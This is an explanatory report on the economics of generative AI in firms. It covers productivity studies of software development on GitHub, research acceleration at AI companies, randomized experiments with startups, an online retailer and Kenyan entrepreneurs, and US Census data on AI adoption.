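Only firms about 25 years old show a dip followed by a rise, and the rise is slight. Young firms gained in both periods, and the oldest had losses they did not recover. The estimates assume that the effect changes smoothly with age, so the figures for the youngest and oldest firms are the least certain. Still, the average J-curve partly reflects a mix of firms with different results. Firms whose strategy put more emphasis on new products and new markets lost less between 2012 and 2017, while an emphasis on low costs made no clear difference.

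Even the modest recovery may be overstated, because the estimate covers only firms that survived until 2021 and omits any that failed because of a bad AI project. McElheran and colleagues also acknowledge that better firms may have adopted AI earlier, and that they cannot tell when the gains began to exceed the losses. The period ends during the pandemic, when firms with good digital systems may have coped better for reasons unrelated to AI.

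## Software development: much more code, fewer extra releases

Software developers were among the first heavy users of generative AI, which produces text and code. Their work is recorded at each step, from writing code to publishing a finished version, so researchers can measure how much of a gain in one step reaches the final product, which was not possible with the factory surveys.

### Why faster coding adds little by itself

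Suppose a team needs 100 hours of work for each new feature: 30 for writing code and 70 for everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. An AI tool then makes coding four times faster. Coding now takes 7.5 hours and the total falls to 77.5, so the team can deliver 100 ÷ 77.5 = 1.29 times as many features. A fourfold gain on one task has raised output by 29 percent. In general, if coding takes a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, output rises by a factor of

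1 / (1 − p + p/k).

However fast coding becomes, this factor stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 1.43 here.

Even the 29 percent assumes that people can move between steps. Suppose a team has ten members, three who only write code and seven who do the rest. If nobody changes jobs, the programmers write four times as much code, but the other seven can't finish any more features than before. Unfinished work piles up at this bottleneck, as half-finished goods seem to have done in some factories that adopted AI. To get the extra 29 percent, the team has to move two of its three programmers to the later steps.

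### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this loss using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The paper combined public activity on the site with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools, and compared three generations of tool. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents, from 2025, write and edit files while the developer supervises. "Async" agents work alone on a whole task and return the result for review.

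GitHub records each stage. Developers bundle related changes into a "commit" and later submit a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Occasionally they package the project as a "release", a numbered version for people to use.

Developers often try a new tool when they are busy, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the output from a busy period to the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They relied mainly on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

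| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

The columns add up to the study's main results of about 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. The releases figure has no separate contribution from async agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. Without async agents, the increase in commits is 145 percent, so the drop from commits to releases is still steep.

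As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect. The other, Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, was associated with 23 percent more commits. If that whole difference arose because busy developers are more likely to adopt new tools, the same bias could explain much of the 36 percent increase for autocomplete but not the 109 percent increase for sync agents.

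The averages also weight occasional and prolific programmers equally. Sync agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who write most of the code. Total commits must therefore have risen by a much smaller percentage than the average across developers.

The release figures are the least certain. They exclude developers who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, who were the majority, and so miss anyone who published a first product with AI's help. The gain was 29 percent for people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but about zero for those who adopted GitHub's sync agent or OpenAI's Codex. Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains. A team that publishes monthly will still have twelve releases a year if each one has twice as many new features. The true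 gain in useful software could well be larger than 30 percent.

### Which steps absorbed the gain

AI tends to write longer code than people do, which may explain part of the gap between the increase in lines of code and the smaller increase in commits. Longer code does not explain why the increases kept shrinking after that stage. With sync agents, commits rose by 109 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Between a commit and a release, someone has to prepare the changes for submission, review and merge them, test the result and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these human steps are why releases rose so much less than commits, although they had no data on how long reviewers took.

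They also fitted a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the previous step's output rises by a factor of A and the human effort stays the same, this step's output rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the percentage by which a step's output initially rises when it receives 1 percent more from the step before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other; at zero, the step needs the two in fixed proportions. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is of limited use without extra human effort.

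With those values, applying the formula five times converts a 228 percent increase in lines of code into about 9 percent more releases. An unlimited supply of code would also yield about 9 percent more, because the human steps already set the limit. Releases rose 20 percent with sync agents, more than the model predicts, which suggests that the agents also helped with later steps. The model is only a rough guide, since it assumes that every step works alike and its two values come from six data points.

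Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025. The first users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same throughout the period, saw no such growth. Over these months, better technology apparently increased individual developers' commits more than practice or gradual changes in their habits did. The study has no data on how employers arranged the work, so it cannot show whether firms that reorganized produced more releases with the same tools.

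### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have changed how they make software more than other firms have. At Anthropic, daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that engineers there increasingly direct and review the work of Claude, the company's AI model, instead of writing code line by line.

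METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined whether Anthropic's research had also sped up, using eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index of test scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other ways of analyzing the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

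The factor of 45 compares the amount of code in two periods, and some of that code presumably went into products unrelated to research. The factor of 2 compares how fast test scores rose. Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out, in which case keeping up the old pace would take more and more work. The gap between the two factors therefore doesn't show that most of the new code is useless, or that bottlenecks cancelled all but a twentieth of the gain.

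The gap shows that the amount of code is a poor guide to research progress. The earlier arithmetic also gives a rough test of whether faster coding alone could explain that progress. Even infinitely fast coding can double a team's output only if coding previously took at least half the team's time. If coding took less than that at Anthropic, and progress is proportional to the work done, then AI must have sped up other steps too, or the company must have added something besides AI.

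Computing power is the most likely addition, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at under half. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI and computing power means what researchers have for experiments. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company has good reason to buy more computers for its researchers when they become more productive, so productivity and computing power would tend to grow together. Whether to credit AI for the extra computers is then partly a matter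 of definition.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which counts against the idea that human steps will soon cap the gains. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which steps METR looked at. They also can't tell how much of Anthropic's gains came from reorganizing its engineers' work, because Anthropic also has early access to its own best models.

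### Uneven success at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably would not increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organization. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, cautions that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

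A second report that November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates were 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

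Success rates like these leave a lot of work for people when one task depends on another. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one does not affect the other, agents will complete both unaided about 20 percent of the time (0.79 × 0.25), and a person will have to find and fix what went wrong in the rest. The rates might be even lower for randomly chosen work, because people choose what to delegate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers mainly gave agents repetitive, well-structured work such as documentation and testing.

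### Removing the bottleneck or moving it

Agents that also review and test code could raise output much more than agents that only write it. For example, suppose the other 70 hours in the first example consist of 40 for review and testing and 30 for decisions and release, and that AI can make either coding or review and testing four times faster.

| | Coding | Review and testing | Decisions and release | Total hours | Output |
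|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Faster coding | 7.5 | 40 | 30 | 77.5 | 129 |
| Faster review and testing | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 143 |
| Both | 7.5 | 10 | 30 | 47.5 | 211 |

The two improvements are complementary, adding 29 and 43 to output separately but 111 together. They also move the bottleneck to decisions and release, which now take 63 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Further improvements in coding and review could not raise output above 333 unless the 30 hours spent on decisions and release also shrank.

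Async agents on GitHub increased the number of pull requests by 72 percent but the number of commits by only 34 percent, because they submit pull requests themselves. They have taken over that step from people but lengthened the queue for the next one. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on later steps.

Review may be harder to hand over to AI than the example implies. When METR tested an agent on real software tasks in 2025, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Models are much better now, but automatic tests still catch only the problems that someone thought to test for, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Some reviews also exist because a mistake could do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Developers seldom had agents change software licenses, for example,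 and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that they wanted to keep control of such decisions, which they might still want even if agents were better.

Firms can also ease the bottleneck by moving people. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blamed workflows designed before AI and recommended smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The ten-person team had to do this to get its 29 percent, though the GitHub study did not test the advice. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. They may also direct many agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers there used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, a cost that labor productivity leaves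 out.

A firm that automated every step would still need customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find and try them. App stores exclude the software that companies write for their own use. Its value would show up in a company's sales or costs, which experiments on whole firms can measure.

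## Experiments on whole firms: startups, an online retailer and small businesses

Records of code and releases cannot show whether a company earns more by using AI. To find out, researchers need to compare businesses that differ only by chance in the AI they have or in what they know about using it. An experiment with startups comes closest to testing the reorganization explanation. All the startups had the same AI tools, but only some learned how other companies had reorganized around AI. In two other experiments, a large online retailer and small businesses in Kenya used AI without any instruction to reorganize.

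### The mapping problem

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) starts from the idea that many firms gain little from AI because they struggle to discover where and how it creates value in their production process. Kim and colleagues call this the mapping problem. Managers can't try every possible use of AI, so they tend to start with familiar tasks, such as drafting emails or answering customers. These uses may save time on steps that weren't limiting the firm's output.

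The business school INSEAD ran the experiment in an online program for startups that began in September 2025. Jakob Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median startup had a team of four. All 515 startups received about $25,000 in computing credits and tools, and a weekly three-hour technical class. Buteau reports in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that just over half had already launched a product and about a third had revenue.

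A lottery assigned 255 of the startups to a treatment group and 260 to a control group. The groups attended separate one-hour workshops each week. Control founders learned general entrepreneurship, such as how to identify likely customers and test a business idea. Treated founders studied companies that had reorganized around AI, using diagrams of the work before and after the change.

Nielsen describes four of these cases. FazeShift, which collects payments owed to businesses, started with an eight-step process in which a clerk moved information between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. Speeding up one step would not have removed these transfers, so FazeShift had AI run the whole process and asked people to handle only the exceptions. Gamma, which makes presentation software, let a single product manager release features that had previously also needed a designer,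 an engineer and a tester. But it had to start checking whether the AI's changes improved the product.

The other two companies changed the order of their work. Ryz Labs used several AI coding tools to build three versions of a product at once, then tested the best one with users on a call. During the call, it used AI to rebuild a feature in response to their comments and tested it again. Ranger, which tests software for other companies, first sold its service with people doing the work. It then automated the routine parts, which let it put off raising money from investors.

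### What changed in the treated startups

Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' weekly reports. The table shows the main differences. Some of the underlying figures come from Nielsen and Buteau.

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 44% more (8.8 instead of 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of having paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
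| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labor | No change |

Almost all the additional tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated founders did not hold more meetings with investors or do more to reach customers. They used AI for research and writing about as often as the controls did, and their additional uses were mostly in product development and strategy.

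In one of the successes, described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, a startup used AI to classify available contracts, check that its bids met the rules and set its prices. During the program, it went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers without hiring technical staff.

Kim and colleagues ranked the startups in each group by revenue and compared those at the same rank. Treated startups had the largest lead over their counterparts at the 90th percentile and above, and a much smaller one in the middle. But startups that began with more customers, revenue or investment did not gain more than others, as thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem*, a critical reading of the paper. Neither did startups whose founders had technical backgrounds.

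A few firms can account for most of the difference in revenue between two groups. In a hypothetical example, each group has ten startups. In the control group, five earn nothing, four earn $1,000 each and one earns $16,000, for a total of $20,000. The treated group is identical except that its best startup earns $34,000. This raises the group's total to $38,000, 1.9 times the control group's, even though only one startup earns more. The real gains were less concentrated, since treated startups were also more likely to win customers.

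### How reliable the revenue gain is

The top tenth of the treated group was only about 25 startups, and even with a lottery, one group can get a few more future successes by luck. A single large contract can also sharply raise a young firm's revenue over ten weeks, so the gain might shrink or grow over a longer period.

A chart that thinkingaides cites shows that 48.1 percent of control startups and 46.6 percent of treated ones had any revenue. It probably describes the end of the program, since only about a third had revenue at the start. If so, the case studies did not increase the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from higher revenue among those that had some. The chart also fits poorly with the figures on customers. If an increase of 11 percentage points is a rise of 18 percent, about 61 percent of control startups had paying customers, which is more than had revenue.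 Some founders may have counted customers who had not yet paid, or the two questions may have covered different periods.

The researchers published their plan for the experiment, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), before the results were in. Its three primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the program. The index covered whether a startup had launched a product, had customers, had revenue and had raised investment. The amount of revenue was one of several secondary outcomes. When researchers examine many outcomes, at least one difference is more likely to look large by chance, so the revenue result needs confirmation more than the increase in AI uses does. The survival result was not yet available when the paper appeared in March 2026.

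The founders supplied the data, and the treated founders knew the program was meant to get them to use AI throughout their firms. They may therefore have reported uses that a control founder would not have thought worth mentioning. Independent reviewers removed invalid and repeated entries but could not add uses that founders had left out. Knowing the program's aim was less likely to make founders misreport customers and revenue.

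The figures on capital and labor are even weaker evidence, because they measure how much money founders expected to raise and which skills they expected to hire for. Treated founders had also learned from the Ranger case that they could put off raising money. Their lower demand for capital may mean that AI had made growth cheaper, or it may only reflect that lesson.

Kim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the work or count errors. One startup replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used AI to plan clinical trials. Mistakes in work like this may not appear for months. The startups also had free computing credits, so a firm paying full price may see its profit rise by less than their revenue did.

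The experiment gives good evidence that treated founders found more uses for AI, and fairly good evidence that they won more customers. The factor of 1.9 is much less certain, and a larger or longer experiment could easily produce a different number.

### Reorganization or just more uses

In the earlier example, output was 98 with the software tool alone and 130 with both the tool and a new workflow. The startup experiment resembles a comparison between those two figures, because every startup had AI tools and the treated ones also learned about new workflows. It does not test complementarity directly, because it had no startups without AI and so cannot show what the tools added by themselves or whether the case studies would have helped without them. But it does suggest that many control startups could have earned more from the tools they already had.

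It is less clear that the treated startups gained by reorganizing. Buteau reports that Kim and colleagues used the lottery as an instrumental variable and estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. The treated startups had 2.7 more uses on average, and 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9, so the calculation attributes the entire revenue gain to the number of uses. This is valid only if the case studies affected revenue in no other way. A founder who had learned to remove handovers, or to build several versions of a product at once, might have earned more without adding any uses, and each use would then have raised revenue by less than 26 percent.

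Some startups did reorganize. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a field services startup that replaced the work of a dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a linked series of AI programs. New uses were also concentrated in product development, which suggests that treated founders looked beyond the easiest tasks.

However, the researchers counted uses of AI and did not record changes in jobs or decision rights. thinkingaides objects that the study's category for product and strategy design included both AI features that customers buy and AI that helps founders plan. The treatment also encouraged founders to build AI into their products. A startup can sell an AI feature and attract customers without changing how its own staff work.

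Even the startups that reorganized had less to change than most firms. A team of four can agree on a new way of working in an afternoon. These startups were more like the later French cotton mills, whose owners could copy a good layout when they built, than like AT&T, which had to convert a running telephone service. The experiment shows that examples from other firms can help founders, but the same workshops might do much less for a company with thousands of employees and settled routines.

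### Adding AI to an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which the firm changed much less. In 2023 and 2024, a large cross-border online retailer added generative AI to seven of its workflows. It randomly chose which customers would encounter the AI or, for advertisements, which products would get AI-written titles. Prices, other inputs and the rest of each workflow stayed the same.

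| Workflow | What happened without AI | Effect of adding AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no service was available | 16.3% more sales |
| Search | Basic translation of the customer's words | 2.9% more sales |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, often short or missing | 2.1% more sales |
| Phone notifications | About 2,000 different messages by people | 1.6% more sales, not distinguishable from zero |
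| Titles of Google advertisements | Titles by sellers | 4.5% fewer sales, not distinguishable from zero |
| Disputed card payments | Replies by sellers or a few outsourced workers | 15% higher success rate |
| Live customer service | Agents in the Philippines without AI translation | 5.2% higher satisfaction |

The last two results come from the retailer's own analysts, who did not report how precise the estimates were. In the other five experiments, the percentages apply only to the customers or products involved. The 16.3 percent gain, for example, applies to customers who asked a question before buying, not to the retailer's total sales.

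AI helped most where the retailer had offered little or nothing before. Staff were busy with problems after purchase, so customers with questions before buying had received only the automatic notice. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5 percent for products whose existing English description was missing or shorter than 50 words, but had no clear effect on sales of products with longer ones. The AI-written advertising titles may have failed because nobody had adapted the model to this kind of advertising. The model dropped phrases such as "New Arrival" that sellers put at the front of titles to attract attention.

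Customers became more likely to buy something, but those who bought did not spend noticeably more. Returns did not increase, and fell for two of the workflows, so the AI does not seem to have led people to make purchases they regretted. Customers with fewer past purchases responded more than experienced ones.

### Human agents and the chatbot

The retailer also tested the chatbot against human agents, and tried having people take over the questions the chatbot could not resolve. Together, these experiments cover the four conditions needed to test for complementarity: neither, the chatbot alone, human agents alone, and both. Most studies of technology lack all four. The table gives average sales per customer, calculated from the published effects.

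| | No human agents | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $1.69 | $1.89 |
| AI chatbot | $1.96 | $2.11 |

Sales were highest with the combination of chatbot and human agents, 25 percent above no service and 11.5 percent above human agents alone, though the second difference is only weakly significant. The researchers call this a complementarity between AI and people. Complementarity would mean that AI adds more when human agents are present, but it added about 27 cents without them and 22 cents with them, and the estimates are too imprecise to show which gain is larger. The human agents also had a different role in the combination, where they answered only what the chatbot could not.

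Sales were similar with the chatbot alone and with human agents alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the 16.3 percent gain shows the value of answering customers' questions at all. The retailer could have had much of that gain earlier by hiring more agents, but AI let it offer the service without them.

### A gain without reorganization?

The retailer's results contradict the strongest version of the reorganization explanation, in which a firm gains nothing from a new technology until it changes its workflows. Better search results raised sales at once, with no new jobs or reporting lines. The existing payment and delivery systems could probably handle the extra orders, since the increase was only 2 or 3 percent.

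But the retailer may have gained quickly because it was already well organized for this kind of technology. It ran its search engine and product pages centrally, so a single change could reach millions of customers. It could also randomize that change and measure its effect within days. A firm whose product records were scattered among departments might have had to reorganize them before a chatbot could give useful answers. The retailer's managers also chose the seven workflows partly because AI seemed feasible and affordable there, so the results are weak evidence about workflows less suited to it.

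The retailer experiments cannot show whether a firm's organization affects its return on AI, because they all took place at one company. Bloom and colleagues could estimate how management affected the return on computers only because the firms they studied were managed differently. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to run these experiments at several retailers that were organized differently.

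The retailer's later behavior suggests it found AI worthwhile. It used AI in more than 40 applications by 2024 and more than 60 by 2025. Daily requests to its AI tools rose from about 50 million in mid-2024 to more than 1 billion by mid-2025. These figures measure use rather than profit, but they suggest that a centrally run company can spread AI through its business quickly once it knows how.

The total gain is harder to estimate. The researchers put it at $4.63 to $5.18 in extra sales per consumer each year, more than half of it from search. This estimate assumes the gains from four workflows can be added together and that effects measured over days or weeks last all year. It excludes the advertising titles, where the estimated effect was negative. Some of the extra sales might otherwise have gone to other retailers, in which case the economy as a whole gained less.

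The researchers did not observe what the AI cost, or whether the retailer later needed fewer staff. In April 2026 their paper was still titled *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), and the later change to "Sales Productivity" describes the evidence better. A firm can sell more without becoming more productive if its costs rise just as fast. Comparing percentage gains also doesn't show that the reorganizing startups gained far more from AI than the retailer did, because the startups had so little revenue to begin with that a few new customers could double it.

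### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

An earlier experiment gave business owners AI advice and let them decide what to do with it. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook in 2023. Their businesses included fast-food restaurants, poultry farms and computer shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

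Half the owners could use WhatsApp to question an AI adviser based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers had adapted it to local conditions, so an owner who needed money might be told about informal savings groups instead of venture capital. The other owners received a standard business guide. Because both groups were offered help, owners with the AI adviser were less likely to report better results merely because someone had offered them help.

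Over the next two months, Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times and combined their revenue and profits into an index. The average effect of the AI adviser on this index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. The adviser may therefore have had no average effect, or a small benefit similar to that of ordinary business training.

The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to look for. They split the owners at the median of revenue and profits before the experiment. The AI adviser reduced performance by nearly 10 percent among owners below the median. Performance rose by about 15 percent among those above it, but that estimate is less certain, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger than the evidence that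 the better performers gained.

The researchers changed their explanation for this difference. In the 2024 version, they thought the weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, concludes that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. This is plausible, since an adviser that offers up to five suggestions leaves the owner to judge which will work. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the lottery decided only which owners received the adviser, not which suggestions they followed.

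Initial performance is also only a rough measure of an owner's judgment. An owner with higher profits may have had more cash to carry out a good suggestion, or a better location to try it in. In either case, the value of the advice depended on something the AI did not supply.

The startup experiment found no such advantage for firms that were ahead at the start. This may be because its founders saw case studies with complete examples of what had worked elsewhere, while the Kenyan owners had to choose among untested suggestions. The startups had also won places in a competitive program, so even the weaker ones may have had capable founders. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a better model might make fewer harmful suggestions. That would protect owners who choose badly, but they would still have to recognize which of the good suggestions suited their business.

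## Generative AI across the economy, 2023 to 2026

The experiments on startups, an online retailer and small businesses show what AI did for the firms that took part, but not how many firms get similar results. Surveys of ordinary businesses are a better guide to that. Their estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, but most of the surveys suggest that few firms have reorganized around it and that its effect on output has so far been small.

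### Why adoption rates differ

The lowest adoption rates come from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, it asks a sixth of its sample of 1.2 million businesses with employees whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's figures, gives a rate of 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier.

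The Bureau counts each firm once, so a bakery with three employees affects the rate as much as a bank with 100,000. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary rate of 18 percent and an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for the winter of 2025–26.

Ramp, which provides a platform for managing business spending, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports an adoption rate of 55.9 percent for September 2026, based on an index of more than 85,000 American businesses. All of them are Ramp customers, who may be more willing to try new software than other firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment data miss free tools and AI features built into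 other software. Payment data also include subscriptions that nobody uses.

Surveys of executives count almost any use of AI, and their adoption rates are higher still. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of US executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

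| Source | What it counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | To November 1, 2026 | 25% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | The same, with each firm counted by its workers | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | US customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
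| Atlanta Fed, employment-weighted | US firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | People whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Allen thinks much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent comes from the Atlanta Fed sampling more large firms and weighting them by employment. But employment weighting raises the Census rate only to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points, so most of the gap must have other causes. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use, and about one in ten answered that they did not know. Senior executives may feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI.

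Rates for individual workers also depend on what counts as use. In a household survey that Allen cites, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week.

### Firm size and a change of question

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's last six surveys through October 4, 2026, to smooth out chance variation.

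| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The national rate is close to the rates for small firms because 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. A large firm also has more departments where someone might be using AI, so it can more easily report using AI without having changed much.

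In Britain, too, larger firms were more likely to use AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, report that 24 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees used it, compared with 44 percent of those with 250 or more. They also found that organizational capital was more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets or that decentralized product development were more likely to use AI. Clear targets were also associated with AI use in American factories.

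The Census Bureau's AI adoption rates from before and after November 2025 are not comparable because the survey question changed. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the rate on that question rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The rate jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau began asking about any business function, and had risen about 7 more points, to 25 percent, by early October 2026. The rise from 10 to 25 percent therefore overstates how much adoption grew.

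The new question affected some industries more than others. Allen reports that the measured rate rose by 159 percent in manufacturing and 47 percent in professional services. The old question probably missed much more of what manufacturers did with AI than of what professional firms did, because a furniture maker that writes advertisements with AI is not using it to produce furniture, while a law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce a service.

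The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The change seems to have made little difference so far. The national rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

### What firms changed in order to use AI

An adoption rate does not show how firms use AI, so the Census Bureau added more detailed questions between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, but the response rate was only around 10 percent. If firms interested in AI were more willing to answer, the true rates of AI use may be lower than the survey's estimates.

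Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT. Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Workers used generative AI most often for writing and editing, followed by searching for information and analyzing documents.

Few firms had reorganized to use AI. Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of adopters said they had changed nothing about the business, 15 percent had trained existing staff, 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. Since about 18 percent of firms used AI at the time, only around 3 percent of American firms had built new workflows for it, and some of those changes may have been minor. A small average gain would be unsurprising at this stage, since adopters in the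 earlier hypothetical example gained only 1 percent on average when one in ten had reorganized.

Tabarrok also found little effect on jobs. In the six months before the survey, AI increased total employment at 2.3 percent of firms and reduced it at 2.0 percent, and the rest reported no change. About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over many tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years.

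Bonney and colleagues found that firms reported better commercial performance if they used AI in more functions, if their workers used it for more tasks, or if they had made more operational investments for it, such as training, new workflows and new technology. Firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more were also more likely to have cut jobs. Using AI for more worker tasks had no clear link with job cuts once the researchers accounted for the other two measures.

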